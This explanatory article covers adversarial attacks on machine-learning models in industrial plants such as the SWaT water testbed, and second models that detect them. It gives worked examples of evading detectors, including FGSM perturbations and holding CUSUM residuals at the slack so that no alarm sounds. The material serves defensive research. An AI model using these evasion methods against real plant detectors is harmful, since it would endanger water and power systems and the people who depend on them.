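# Using machine learning to defend cyber-physical systems against attacks on other machine-learning models

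## What is being protected, and from what?

A cyber-physical system is a group of computers and networks that senses and acts on a physical process, such as a water plant, a power grid or a car. *Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System* (Adepu, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) describes computing and communication parts that interact with sensors and actuators in a feedback loop. In a cyber-physical system, a measurement triggers an action that changes the next measurement, whereas a weather station only collects measurements. *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* (Olowononi, Rawat and Liu, 2021) uses control action to distinguish cyber-physical systems from the wider internet of things.

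Operators of cyber-physical systems increasingly rely on machine-learning models, programs that learn from example data rather than follow hand-written rules. These models forecast demand, recognise objects, steer equipment and raise alarms. An attacker who can manipulate a model's input data may be able to make its output wrong, sometimes with a change too small for a person to notice. One proposed remedy is to add a second machine-learning model, called the defending model, which checks the inputs of the first, called the protected model, and reports signs of an attack.

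### One water tank

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small research plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, begins with a single tank of raw water. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) lists its parts. A sensor, LIT-101, measures the water level. A motorised valve, MV-101, lets water in, and a pump, P-101, sends it on to the next stage. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that runs a fixed control program, sits between the sensor and the machinery. In the simplest scheme, the PLC opens the valve when the level reading falls below a low mark and closes it when the reading passes a high one.

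A supervisory computer, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the PLC. iTrust, the research centre that runs the plant, says in *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* that this computer monitors the process at intervals and can override the PLC's program, while a database called the historian stores the readings.

The PLC's only information about the water level is the reading it receives over the network, and Goh and colleagues tested the effects of falsifying that reading. Trying to make the first tank overflow, they shut off the pump and held the LIT-101 reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes. The plant's readings took nearly two hours to settle. In another test, they raised the level reading for a third-stage tank to 1,100 mm for about seven minutes. The PLC ran the pump as if the tank held plenty of water, and the actual level fell below the low mark. A longer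 attack could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

Neither test involved a learned model. The control program worked correctly on a false number. A learned model in the same loop is also vulnerable to false numbers, and even a small change from the true number can flip its output if the change is in the right direction.

### Where a learned model may sit

Engineers could add a learned model to the tank at four points.

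| Place | What the model does at the tank | What a wrong output does |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the water level from a camera image | Every later step works from a false level |
| Prediction or state estimation | Forecasts demand, or infers the level from the flows when the level sensor fails | The tank fills too early, too late or too far |
| Control | Chooses the valve and pump settings | The tank overflows or the pump runs dry |
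| Anomaly detection | Compares the readings with learned normal behaviour and raises an alarm on departures | A real attack passes in silence, or staff chase a false alarm |

Model errors differ greatly in how directly they affect the water. A control model's error moves the valve immediately. A forecasting error usually leaves time for correction, because the actual demand will show up in the next day's readings. An anomaly detector's error causes harm only if something else happens that the detector should have reported. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tank of sulphuric acid that can overflow without anyone noticing, because an attacker has altered the flow readings so that the detector finds nothing unusual.

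A real installation may contain several of these models. A self-driving car, for instance, combines vision and planning. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) point out in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* that researchers understand much less about how deceiving one model affects the whole system.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) maintains a standard vocabulary for attacks on learned models and sorts them by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a model that is already trained and in use. The altered input, called an adversarial example, closely resembles the original but produces a different output. At the tank, an attacker might shift a few readings slightly so that an anomaly detector classes an overflow as normal operation.

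Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters before the model is finished. Some poisoning degrades the model's overall performance. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead plants a hidden behaviour during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. A detector with a backdoor could pass every acceptance test and still fail to raise an alarm whenever the pattern appears in the readings. NIST notes that a backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the inputs of the running model.

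Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its training data and structure. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs but knows little or nothing else. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's structure but not its parameters.

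Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their review of evasion because they judged them less feasible in real cyber-physical systems. That seems fair for an outsider attacking over the internet, but less so for an insider or someone who can buy the same commercial detector and take it apart. According to NIST, white-box attacks are also worth studying because they show how a system holds up against the worst adversary. NIST's definition of white-box also includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

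The boundary between the categories is not strict. An attacker without access to a model can train a substitute, compute adversarial examples against it, and use them on the real target, where they often still work. Attackers can also query the target directly. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is trivial traffic for a cloud service. In a plant that records one set of readings a second, 1,000 queries would take about 17 minutes, and each would be a set of false readings that somebody might notice.

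### How a small change flips an output

The best-known recipe for an adversarial example is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It needs white-box access, and it takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. For each reading in x, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the loss changes as that reading increases. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry, so every reading moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

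A made-up detector with two sensors shows how this works. Its inputs are the tank's water level x₁ and outflow x₂, both scaled from 0 to 1. The detector computes a score z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1, converts it into a probability of trouble p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and raises an alarm when p exceeds 0.5. A high water level with little outflow raises the score.

Suppose the tank is overfilling and the true readings are 0.80 for level and 0.60 for outflow. Then z = 3.2 − 1.8 − 1 = 0.4, so p is about 0.60 and the alarm sounds. The correct label is "trouble", for which the usual loss is J = −ln p. Its gradient with respect to the two readings is −(1 − p) × (4, −3), roughly (−1.6, +1.2), so its signs are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the reported level to 0.70 and raises the reported outflow to 0.70. Now z = 2.8 − 2.1 − 1 = −0.3, p drops to about 0.43, and the alarm stays off even though the tank's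 true level has not changed.

The score fell by 0.7, which is ε times the sum of the two weights (0.1 × (4 + 3)). Each further sensor adds its own weight to that sum. With 50 such readings and weights averaging 3.5, a detector's score would fall by the same amount if each reading shifted by only 0.004. Goodfellow and his co-authors gave essentially this explanation for the whole phenomenon, arguing that neural networks behave linearly enough for many tiny changes to add up. In one of their tests on images, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

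The attacker's main choice is ε. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an attack on an image classifier with a larger ε succeeds more often but changes the image more visibly. The equivalent on an operator's screen would be a jump in a trend line.

Tests of defences often use three stronger methods. Projected gradient descent repeats the gradient step many times and, after each step, pulls the result back inside the permitted range of change. DeepFool approximates the network by a linear function to find a small change that produces a wrong class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proposed the method as a way to measure how robust a network is. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the input closest to the original that still yields the wrong output.

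Closeness can be measured by the largest change to any single reading, by the overall distance between the original and altered readings, or by the number of readings changed. The choice matters more for a plant than for a photograph. For the tank, the number of changed readings may be the most informative measure, because an attacker has to gain control of each sensor signal or find a point in the network that many of them pass through.

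Attackers also cannot make every change they compute. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker must keep a forged tank level below the tank's maximum and leave some fields of a network message, such as the protocol type, unchanged for the attack to work. NIST cites two studies of network-security models in which methods borrowed from image recognition produced examples that could not exist as real traffic.

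### Has this happened in a working plant?

NIST's survey of prominent real-world attacks includes none on a machine-learning model in a working plant. Its evasion cases concern identity checks and web security. The face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps in the second half of 2020. Researchers also examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The poisoning cases involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's spam filter for Gmail and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.

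The list covers only prominent cases, so it may omit attacks on plants. Operators might also mistake the effects of a deceived model for a faulty sensor. Even so, the lack of plant cases in the list is a reason to be cautious about claims of how such attackers would behave. In the phishing case, the attackers cropped, masked and blurred images rather than computing gradients. A defending model trained only on gradient-based examples could well miss such crude methods.

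### The two-model arrangement

Write x for the plant's readings at a given moment and f(x) for the output of the protected model. The defending model D receives x as well, sometimes together with information from inside f, and returns one of two verdicts, accept or reject. The arrangement comes down to one rule:

> Use f(x) only if D(x) accepts.

D does not repair f, so when D rejects an input, the valve has to be controlled some other way, such as by an operator, by a fixed program or by keeping the last safe setting. The rule doesn't specify which. D can also accept a manipulated input or reject a harmless one. It adds a second condition for the attacker, who now needs an altered input x′ for which f(x′) is wrong and D(x′) accepts. How much this hinders the attacker depends on how D works and how much the attacker knows about it.

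The consequences of D's errors also depend on what f does. If f controls the valve, an attack that D misses moves the valve wrongly. When D rejects a harmless input, the valve gets no command from f while the water keeps coming, so even rare false rejections can disturb the process. If f only raises alarms, each error matters less. The typical example is an intrusion detection system, which is software that monitors network traffic or process data for signs of an attack. When D misses an attack on this kind of model, the plant loses a warning, but the attacker still has to take a separate action to cause harm. When D rejects a harmless input, someone spends a few minutes checking it.

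Most of the published evidence concerns models that only raise alarms. Olowononi and colleagues trace the use of machine learning in cybersecurity back to intrusion detection and observe that much research on attacking and defending such models has focused on intrusion detectors and spam filters. This is probably partly because a researcher can test a detector on recorded traffic, whereas testing a controller requires a plant or a good simulator that responds to its commands. A high score for a model defending an intrusion detector is weak evidence that the same design would work for a controller, because the decision and the time available to make it are both different.

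### The Singapore testbeds

Much of the physical data for this research comes from two installations that belong to iTrust, the cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT, the plant with the tank described above, opened in March 2015 and treats about 19 litres of water a minute. Its six stages are intake, chemical pre-treatment, ultrafiltration, removal of chlorine by ultraviolet light, reverse osmosis, and a last stage that stores the treated water and cleans the filters.

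Goh and colleagues recorded SWaT continuously for 11 days, seven in normal operation and four with attacks. They took one reading a second from 51 sensors and actuators, which gave 946,722 rows of data. They count 36 attacks, 26 of which each targeted a single point in the plant. The dataset notes in iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* list 41 attacks for the same four days, so two studies that report "attacks detected" on this recording may be using different totals.

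WADI (Water Distribution) followed in July 2016. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes a three-stage testbed that moves about 38 litres of water a minute from two raw-water tanks through two elevated reservoirs to six consumer tanks, with a return tank at the end. It can take its water from SWaT, which lets researchers study how problems in water treatment spread to distribution. The WADI recording covers more days and more sensors and actuators than SWaT's but contains fewer attacks. The data notes in *Water Distribution (WaDi)* list 14 normal days, two days with 15 attacks, and 123 sensors and actuators. In 2019 iTrust released a new version without the readings from periods when the plant was unstable.

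SWaT uses real pumps and real water, which is a considerable advantage over simulation. But its recorded attacks were on the plant. The researchers replaced sensor values in messages on the plant's network, and there was no learned model to deceive. Anyone testing a defending model has to train an anomaly detector on the recording, compute adversarial examples against it, and then see whether a second model detects them. "Attack" therefore has two meanings in this literature, and a detection rate for spoofed sensors measures something different from a detection rate for adversarial examples.

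### Four measures of a detector

Every verdict of a detector falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an attacked input that sets off the alarm, and a false negative (FN) is one that does not. A false positive (FP) is a harmless input that sets off the alarm, and a true negative (TN) is one that passes quietly. Four measures follow from the counts:

- Detection rate, also called recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacked inputs that set off an alarm.
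- False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless inputs that set off an alarm.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are justified.
- F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single figure that is high only when precision and recall are both high.

The first two describe the detector's behaviour on each kind of input separately, but precision and F1 also depend on how common attacks are in the test data. For example, a sensor read once a second produces 86,400 readings a day, and a 12-minute attack affects 720 of them. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 684 of the attacked readings and about 857 of the 85,680 harmless ones, for a precision of 44% and an F1 of about 0.6. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and harmless readings, the same detector would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97.

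Many studies also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. On the day just described, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.2% accurate.

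## How can one model tell that another is being attacked?

The rule "use f(x) only if D(x) accepts" doesn't specify how D detects altered inputs. Attackers design these inputs to look harmless, so D has to rely on some trace the alteration leaves. Researchers have looked for such traces in the input itself, in the protected model's internal workings, in disagreements between models, and in departures from the usual relationship between sensor readings.

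Engineers could also harden f instead of adding D. The usual method is adversarial training, in which they compute adversarial examples against f, label each one correctly and add them to f's training data. Unlike adding a separate detector, this changes f. According to *TAD* (Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues, 2022), retraining can make f worse at its original task, and an operator cannot always retrain an installed system.

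Debicha and colleagues repeat an argument that detecting altered inputs should be easier than classifying them correctly. Anyone with a hardened classifier already has a detector, because if it disagrees with the ordinary classifier, that is a sign that the input was altered. This shows only that detection is no harder than correct classification, which may itself be very hard.

D's task also differs from that of an intrusion detection system. In *MANDA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues call an input clean if nobody has altered it to fool the model, even when it belongs to an ordinary network attack. By this definition, a plain overflow at the water tank is a clean input, and f should report it. D should react when an attacker has altered the readings of an overflow so that f doesn't report it.

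Wang, Chen and colleagues place D in front of f, so a rejected input never reaches f. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) describe two other layouts in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. In the sequential layout, f checks the traffic first and D examines only what f classes as harmless. In the parallel layout, both examine all traffic, which counts as harmless only if both class it as harmless. The sequential layout needs less computation, but D never receives an input that an attacker altered to trigger a false alarm from f.

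### A classifier trained on altered inputs

The most direct design treats the problem as ordinary classification. D receives the same readings as f and estimates the probability that someone has altered them. It rejects them when this estimate exceeds a cut-off.

The training examples come from attacks that the defenders carry out themselves. Debicha and colleagues labelled a set of network traffic records clean, then used an attack computed against the protected model to make an altered copy of each, which they labelled adversarial. They built one such dataset for each of four attacks (the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) and a mixed dataset in which each attack supplied a quarter of the altered records. To keep the altered records plausible, they limited the changes to 10% and left fields such as the protocol type untouched. They concede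 that the altered records may still not resemble realistic traffic, because they changed the numbers computed from the traffic rather than the traffic itself.

The meaning of D's output, like its precision, depends on how common altered inputs are. If D is well calibrated after training on equal numbers of altered and unaltered inputs, an output of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the input is altered. If only one input in 1,000 is altered in the running plant, the same output means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The operator therefore needs a cut-off much higher than 0.5 and will miss more attacks.

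This design assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the training data. Debicha and colleagues describe a weakness of adversarial training called the blind-spot problem, in which a model may not withstand a family of attacks that was missing from its training set. The same reasoning applies to a detector that learns from a fixed list of attacks.

### A classifier that reads the protected model's layers

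A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of small units, each of which outputs a number called its activation. Two inputs can receive the same classification with very different activations, so an altered overflow that f classes as normal may still produce an unusual pattern of activations.

Debicha and colleagues describe how earlier researchers used such patterns. The researchers ran clean and altered inputs through the protected model, recorded the activations for each, and labelled each recording clean or adversarial. They then trained D on the labelled recordings. D again outputs a probability, but it takes f's activations as input.

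D can also contain some of f's layers. Debicha and colleagues used an intrusion detector with three hidden layers of 256 units each. They built three detectors for it, which took in the first layer, the first two layers and all three. Each detector added two new layers of its own. They compared three ways of handling the layers that came from f:

- **Frozen layers.** D shares f's layers, and training changes only the new ones. This leaves f as it was, but D has to make do with features that f learned for a different task.
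- **Shared layers that keep learning.** Training also adjusts the layers that D has in common with f. This can suit D better, at the risk of changing f's performance.
- **Copied layers.** D receives its own copy and training adjusts the copy, so f stays the same. The price is a larger detector.

Debicha and colleagues chose to copy layers from f into D. Once training has changed the copy, D no longer reads f's activations. It is closer to an ordinary classifier that starts with parameters f learned from network traffic instead of random ones.

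Debicha and colleagues also combined the outputs of several detectors by majority vote, by averaging their confidence, and by the Dempster-Shafer rule, which merges degrees of belief from separate sources. Combining detectors should help most when they receive different information, but three detectors on the same chain of layers receive much of the same information. In a second version, the researchers split the traffic features into groups and gave each group its own network and detector, which makes the outputs more independent.

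Like the plain classifier, this design needs examples of attacks. It also needs access to f's parameters, which a plant may not have if it bought f as a sealed product. Whenever the supplier updates f, the defenders have to compute new attacks and retrain D.

Debicha and colleagues assume an attacker who knows f completely but knows nothing about D. They argue that f is easier to guess because intrusion detectors tend to use well-known models, whereas no defence has become standard. This assumption is reasonable for an outsider, but it makes the defence depend partly on keeping D secret. Wang, Chen and colleagues assume a slightly stronger attacker, who also knows f completely and can submit inputs to D and see its verdicts.

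### Reconstruction: can the readings be rebuilt?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) explains how designers prevent it from simply copying. In the simplest kind, an encoder passes the input through a bottleneck, a layer with fewer units than there are readings, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that layer's output. Because the bottleneck is so small, the network has to learn how the readings usually go together.

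The score is the reconstruction error. For n readings x₁ to xₙ and their rebuilt versions x̂₁ to x̂ₙ, a common form is the root-mean-square error:

$$e(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2}$$

D rejects an input x when its reconstruction error, e(x), exceeds a threshold. The network is trained only on normal data, so it should reconstruct normal readings well and unfamiliar combinations of readings badly.

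Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe normally agree. An autoencoder with a single unit in the middle could learn to store the average of their readings and output it twice. It would rebuild readings of 0.60 and 0.60 perfectly. If an attacker raises the second reading to 0.80, the average becomes 0.70, so both rebuilt values differ from the readings by 0.10 and e(x) is 0.10. If the attacker raises both readings to 0.80, the error returns to zero, because the autoencoder has learned only that the meters agree and has no information about the actual flow.

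*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of image attacks, mentions one possible reason that adversarial examples are hard to rebuild. The alterations push an input off the manifold of natural inputs, the thin region within the space of all possible inputs where real data lie. An autoencoder learns that region from examples and measures roughly how far an input has strayed from it.

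However, the distance may be tiny. In the earlier example with 50 sensors, shifting every reading by 0.004 was enough to prevent the alarm. Even if an autoencoder rebuilt the original readings perfectly, the error would be only 0.004, which ordinary sensor noise could easily hide.

Bunzel and Siwakoti built two detectors for PANDA, a known attack on intrusion detectors that disguises malicious network traffic by changing only the time gaps between packets. In their experiments, the protected model is itself an autoencoder, which classifies traffic as malicious when its reconstruction error is high. A second autoencoder of the same kind on the same data would add little, so their detectors measure something else.

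One small autoencoder reads only packet timing. It takes the time gaps before 235 successive packets, with each gap written as 32 binary digits, giving 7,520 inputs. Because the inputs are zeros and ones, the error formula uses cross-entropy instead of squared differences. If the network rebuilds a digit as x̂, the error is −ln x̂ when the digit is 1 and −ln(1 − x̂) when it is 0. For example, a 1 rebuilt as 0.9 adds about 0.11, and a 1 rebuilt as 0.2 adds about 1.6. The score is the average error over all 7,520 digits.

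Bunzel and Siwakoti trained this network on clean timing data and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of its errors on clean traffic, so about one clean window in 100 exceeds it. This method requires no examples of attacks, but the one-in-100 rate holds only while the traffic resembles the calibration data. Bunzel and Siwakoti expect other networks to need new thresholds.

Their other detector works with the protected autoencoder's errors. It arranges the packet data as an image of 235 columns, 32 of which encode timing, and computes the share of the total error that falls in the timing columns:

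$$S = \frac{\text{error in the timing columns}}{\text{error in all columns}}$$

If the error were spread evenly, S would be 32/235, or about 0.14. The detector rejects traffic when S reaches 0.16. Using a share helps because a generally poor reconstruction raises the score only if the error is concentrated in the timing columns.

Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that both detectors rely on knowledge of what PANDA alters. An attacker who changed other fields and left the timing nearly normal could evade them, and the experiments assume an attacker who does not know that the detectors exist. A detector trained only on clean data can therefore still depend on an assumption about the attack, through its designers' choice of which readings to check.

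### Inconsistency: does the verdict fit the data?

MANDA, the detector that Wang, Chen and colleagues developed for network intrusion systems, checks whether f's verdict on an input conflicts with two other facts: which class of data the input lies close to, and how close it lies to f's decision boundary, the line in the space of inputs where f's verdict changes.

Altered traffic has to remain malicious, or the attack achieves nothing, so it probably stays near other malicious traffic. The attacker also prefers small changes, so the altered input probably lies just past the model's decision boundary.

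To find the nearest class, Wang, Chen and colleagues use a second model, M, that spreads known labels from example to example across the data. Inputs that lie close together, or on the same connected structure, tend to receive the same label. M produces a list p of class probabilities, and f produces its own list q. The first score compares the two:

$$\text{score}_1 = \|p\| + \|q\| - \|p + q\|$$

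The bars denote the length of a list treated as an arrow. If two arrows point the same way, the length of their sum equals the sum of their lengths, so the score is zero. Suppose M gives a 90% probability of "malicious" and 10% of "benign", while f gives 20% and 80%. With ordinary Euclidean lengths, the score is 0.91 + 0.82 − 1.42, or about 0.31. If f had given 80% and 20%, roughly agreeing with M, the score would be about 0.004.

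The second score measures closeness to the boundary. MANDA makes N copies of the input, adds a little random noise to each, and runs all of them through f. Writing xᵢ for the noisy copies,

$$\text{score}_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f(x_i)\| - \frac{1}{N}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\right\|$$

The score is zero when f gives the same probabilities for every copy, and it rises as those probabilities diverge. A little noise barely changes f's output when the input is far from the decision boundary, but it puts copies on both sides when the input is close.

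In the two-sensor tank detector, with its score z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 1, the attacker's forged readings of 0.70 for both level and outflow give z = −0.3. If each reading receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, z has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 27% of the noisy copies change the verdict. For a quiet tank with a level of 0.30 and an outflow of 0.60, z is −1.6 and fewer than one copy in 1,000 changes the verdict. But the true readings of the overflow, 0.80 and 0.60, give z = 0.4, and about 21% of their copies change the verdict too. If the detector rejects readings when the share of changed verdicts exceeds a threshold, a threshold low enough to reject the forgery comfortably might also reject these genuine readings.

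Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary test can reject clean inputs, but they argue that very few correctly classified clean inputs lie near the boundary when the data have many dimensions. The tank example exaggerates the problem because it has only two dimensions, though the test could also reject clean inputs from a plant that often operates close to an alarm limit.

Each test can work alone, with a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for clean data. The full version of MANDA combines them with a logistic regression, a simple classifier. To train it, Wang, Chen and colleagues generated adversarial examples from the training data and computed both scores for clean and altered inputs. Only this full version needs adversarial examples, but every version of MANDA needs labelled malicious traffic. Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), in *NetDiffuser*, consider this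 requirement impractical in some settings.

An older detector called Artifact uses related evidence. According to Kumar and colleagues, it estimates how densely the training data surround an input and combines that with the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network, which represents how uncertain its parameters are. Wang, Chen and colleagues object that building Artifact requires many adversarial examples.

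MANDA's assumption about attackers is harder to apply to a physical plant. In a network, the traffic that f examines is also the attack, so the attacker cannot make it entirely harmless. A forged sensor reading only describes the process. While the tank overflows, the attacker could send readings recorded on an ordinary day, which would lie among the normal data and far from the boundary. Kravchik and Shabtai note that Stuxnet, the malware that targeted nuclear centrifuges in Iran, replayed valid states to the supervisory system while it sent malicious commands. Neither of MANDA's tests is designed to detect such a replay.

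### Cross-prediction: does each sensor fit the others?

Sensors in a plant measure parts of one physical process, so many readings are partly predictable from the rest. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) gives a general form of the idea. For each sensor s, engineers train a separate model fₛ on normal data to predict the reading yₛ from all the other readings, written y₋ₛ. The score is the residual, the gap between the predicted and the observed value:

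$$r_s = |f_s(y_{-s}) - y_s|$$

Each sensor has its own threshold, and a residual above that threshold raises an alarm. The predictor can be a linear regression, which adds up the other sensors' readings with learned weights, a neural network, or a combination that averages the two models' predictions.

This design checks every reading and also uses it as an input to the other predictors. An attacker who lowers the reported tank level also changes the predictions for the flow meters, which may make an untouched meter look wrong. To stay hidden, the attacker has to keep every residual below its threshold at the same time, which probably means controlling many sensors. This may not stop a capable attacker, because the same paper develops attacks that satisfy all the constraints.

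A model can also predict a plant's state from recent data. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Their detector reads a window of recent sensor and actuator values from the plant's historian, predicts the next state and compares it with the values that arrive. They extended an earlier detector for SWaT's first stage to the whole plant and built another for WADI.

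In that study, the recurrent network was the protected model, and the researchers tried to deceive it. The same design can serve as D because it needs no information about f. One set of predictors could check the readings before they reach a forecasting model, a controller or another anomaly detector. However, D would miss an alteration that flips f's output without disturbing the relations between sensors, because it would leave no residual.

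A large residual also does not prove that an attack has occurred. In an example from Kravchik and Shabtai, a valve opens but the water level does not rise as expected. Someone may have falsified the level reading, or the sensor may be broken.

The two sources of prediction also miss different attacks. One manipulation that Jia and colleagues list raises the reported level in SWaT's first tank by 1 mm every second. In a short extract from the plant's log, the tank's level rises by about 0.2 mm a second as it fills. A predictor that starts from the latest reported level would therefore differ from the next reading by only about 0.8 mm, even after the readings had drifted far from the true level. If random errors were larger than that, a threshold on single residuals set high enough to ignore them could miss the attack indefinitely.

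### Adding up small residuals

A detector can respond to persistent small errors by keeping a running total. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) distinguishes a stateless test, which compares each residual with a threshold, from a stateful one, which also takes earlier residuals into account. A popular stateful test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$S[i] = \max(0,\; S[i-1] + d[i] - c)$$

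Here d[i] is the size of the residual at step i, and c is the slack, a fixed allowance for ordinary error. The sum S starts at zero. At each step, S grows by the difference if the residual exceeds the slack, and shrinks if the residual is smaller. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ, and S then returns to zero.

With a residual of 0.6, a slack of 0.1 and a threshold of 2, the sum grows by 0.5 at every step:

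| Step | Residual d | d − c | Sum S | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 | No |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes, alarm |

At the fourth step, S equals the threshold but does not exceed it, so the alarm comes at the fifth. A residual of 0.15 would also trigger the alarm, but only at step 41.

If the attacker holds the residual at 0.1, each step adds 0.1 to S and subtracts 0.1, so S stays at zero and the alarm never sounds.

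The zero in the formula keeps a long quiet period from delaying a later alarm. Suppose ordinary residuals average 0.05. Without the floor at zero, S would fall by 0.05 a step and reach −50 after 1,000 steps. An attack with a residual of 0.6 would then take 105 steps to raise an alarm instead of five.

Engineers have to set the slack before the threshold. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) explains that if the slack is too small for the plant's normal residuals, S keeps growing until it crosses the threshold, however high the threshold is. Once the slack is large enough to prevent this, engineers choose a threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks pass.

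*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes another way to choose thresholds for its single-residual test. The defender assumes the attacker will know the thresholds and respond with the most damaging attack that stays below them. The defender then looks for thresholds that limit this damage while keeping the number of false alarms close to an agreed baseline.

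CUSUM limits how large a hidden attack can be. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) considers an attacker who keeps S at or below the threshold. If S starts at zero, the residuals over k steps can add up to at most τ + kc. With the values above, that is 12 over 100 steps, or an average of 0.12 per step. In the long run, the slack c determines how large an error an attacker can maintain.

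The harm from such an error depends on the predictor. If D predicts one flow meter's reading from that of another meter, which the attacker cannot tamper with, a residual of 0.1 means that the reported flow is wrong by 0.1 in total. But if D predicts the tank level from the last reported level, the errors accumulate. With a reading every second and residuals in millimetres, a constant residual of 0.1 moves the reported level 360 mm from the true level in an hour. According to Jia and colleagues, the top of the acceptable range for SWaT's first tank is 1,100 mm.

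The running total also delays detection. A single-residual test with a threshold of 0.5 would have reported the residual of 0.6 at once, whereas the CUSUM in the table takes five steps. If f is a controller, it may have sent several wrong commands by then.

### Attack examples or normal data only?

Training D on attacks requires adversarial examples, while reconstruction and cross-prediction require only records of normal operation. Kravchik and Shabtai prefer normal data for industrial plants because detectors that learn from labelled attacks are limited to the attacks in their training data. They add that very few attacks on industrial control systems are known. Defenders can compute as many adversarial examples as they like, but only with attack methods they have thought of.

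A detector trained only on normal data does not need a list of attacks, and it can detect an unanticipated attack if the attack disturbs the patterns it has learned. However, its alarms are less specific, because a new pump or a worn valve can change the relations between readings as much as an attacker can. A classifier trained on both clean and altered inputs could ignore some of these changes if its clean examples include them.

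The designs also age for different reasons:

| Design | Data needed | When engineers must update it | A likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the readings | Clean and altered inputs | A new attack method appears, or f changes | A clean input that resembles a training attack |
| Classifier on f's layers | Clean and altered inputs, and access to f | A new attack method appears, or f changes | A rare clean input with unusual activations |
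| Reconstruction | Normal inputs | The plant or its traffic changes | A rare but legitimate operating state |
| MANDA | Labelled normal and malicious inputs; altered ones for the full version | The data or f change | A clean input near the decision boundary |
| Cross-prediction | Normal sensor data | The plant changes | A faulty sensor |

The choice also determines what defenders can measure before they switch D on. With normal data alone, they can set the false positive rate but cannot estimate the detection rate, because they have no attacks to test against. With a collection of attacks, they can measure both, although the detection rate applies only to attacks like those in the collection.

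The normal data used for training must be complete as well as clean. An autoencoder trained on SWaT's seven normal days has no examples of a pump after another year of use, so gradual wear could push its error over the threshold even without an attack.

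## What have studies of network and power-grid intrusion detectors found?

A defending model trained on computed attacks usually does well in tests on those same attacks. Operators can't choose an attacker's method, so a test on unfamiliar attacks is more useful to them. Debicha and colleagues ran such a test on two public collections of network traffic: NSL-KDD, which researchers often use to compare intrusion detectors, and the more recent CIC-IDS2017.

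Projected gradient descent attacks lowered the protected intrusion detector's F1 score on NSL-KDD from 83% to 38%, and fast gradient sign method attacks lowered it on CIC-IDS2017 from 98% to 48%.

### Training on one attack, testing on another

Debicha and colleagues chose copied layers after a trial with gradient-sign attacks on NSL-KDD. Detectors with frozen layers scored 84% to 86% on average, while those with copied layers scored about 97%. Retraining shared layers worked almost as well but lowered the intrusion detector's F1 by 0.6% to 4.8%.

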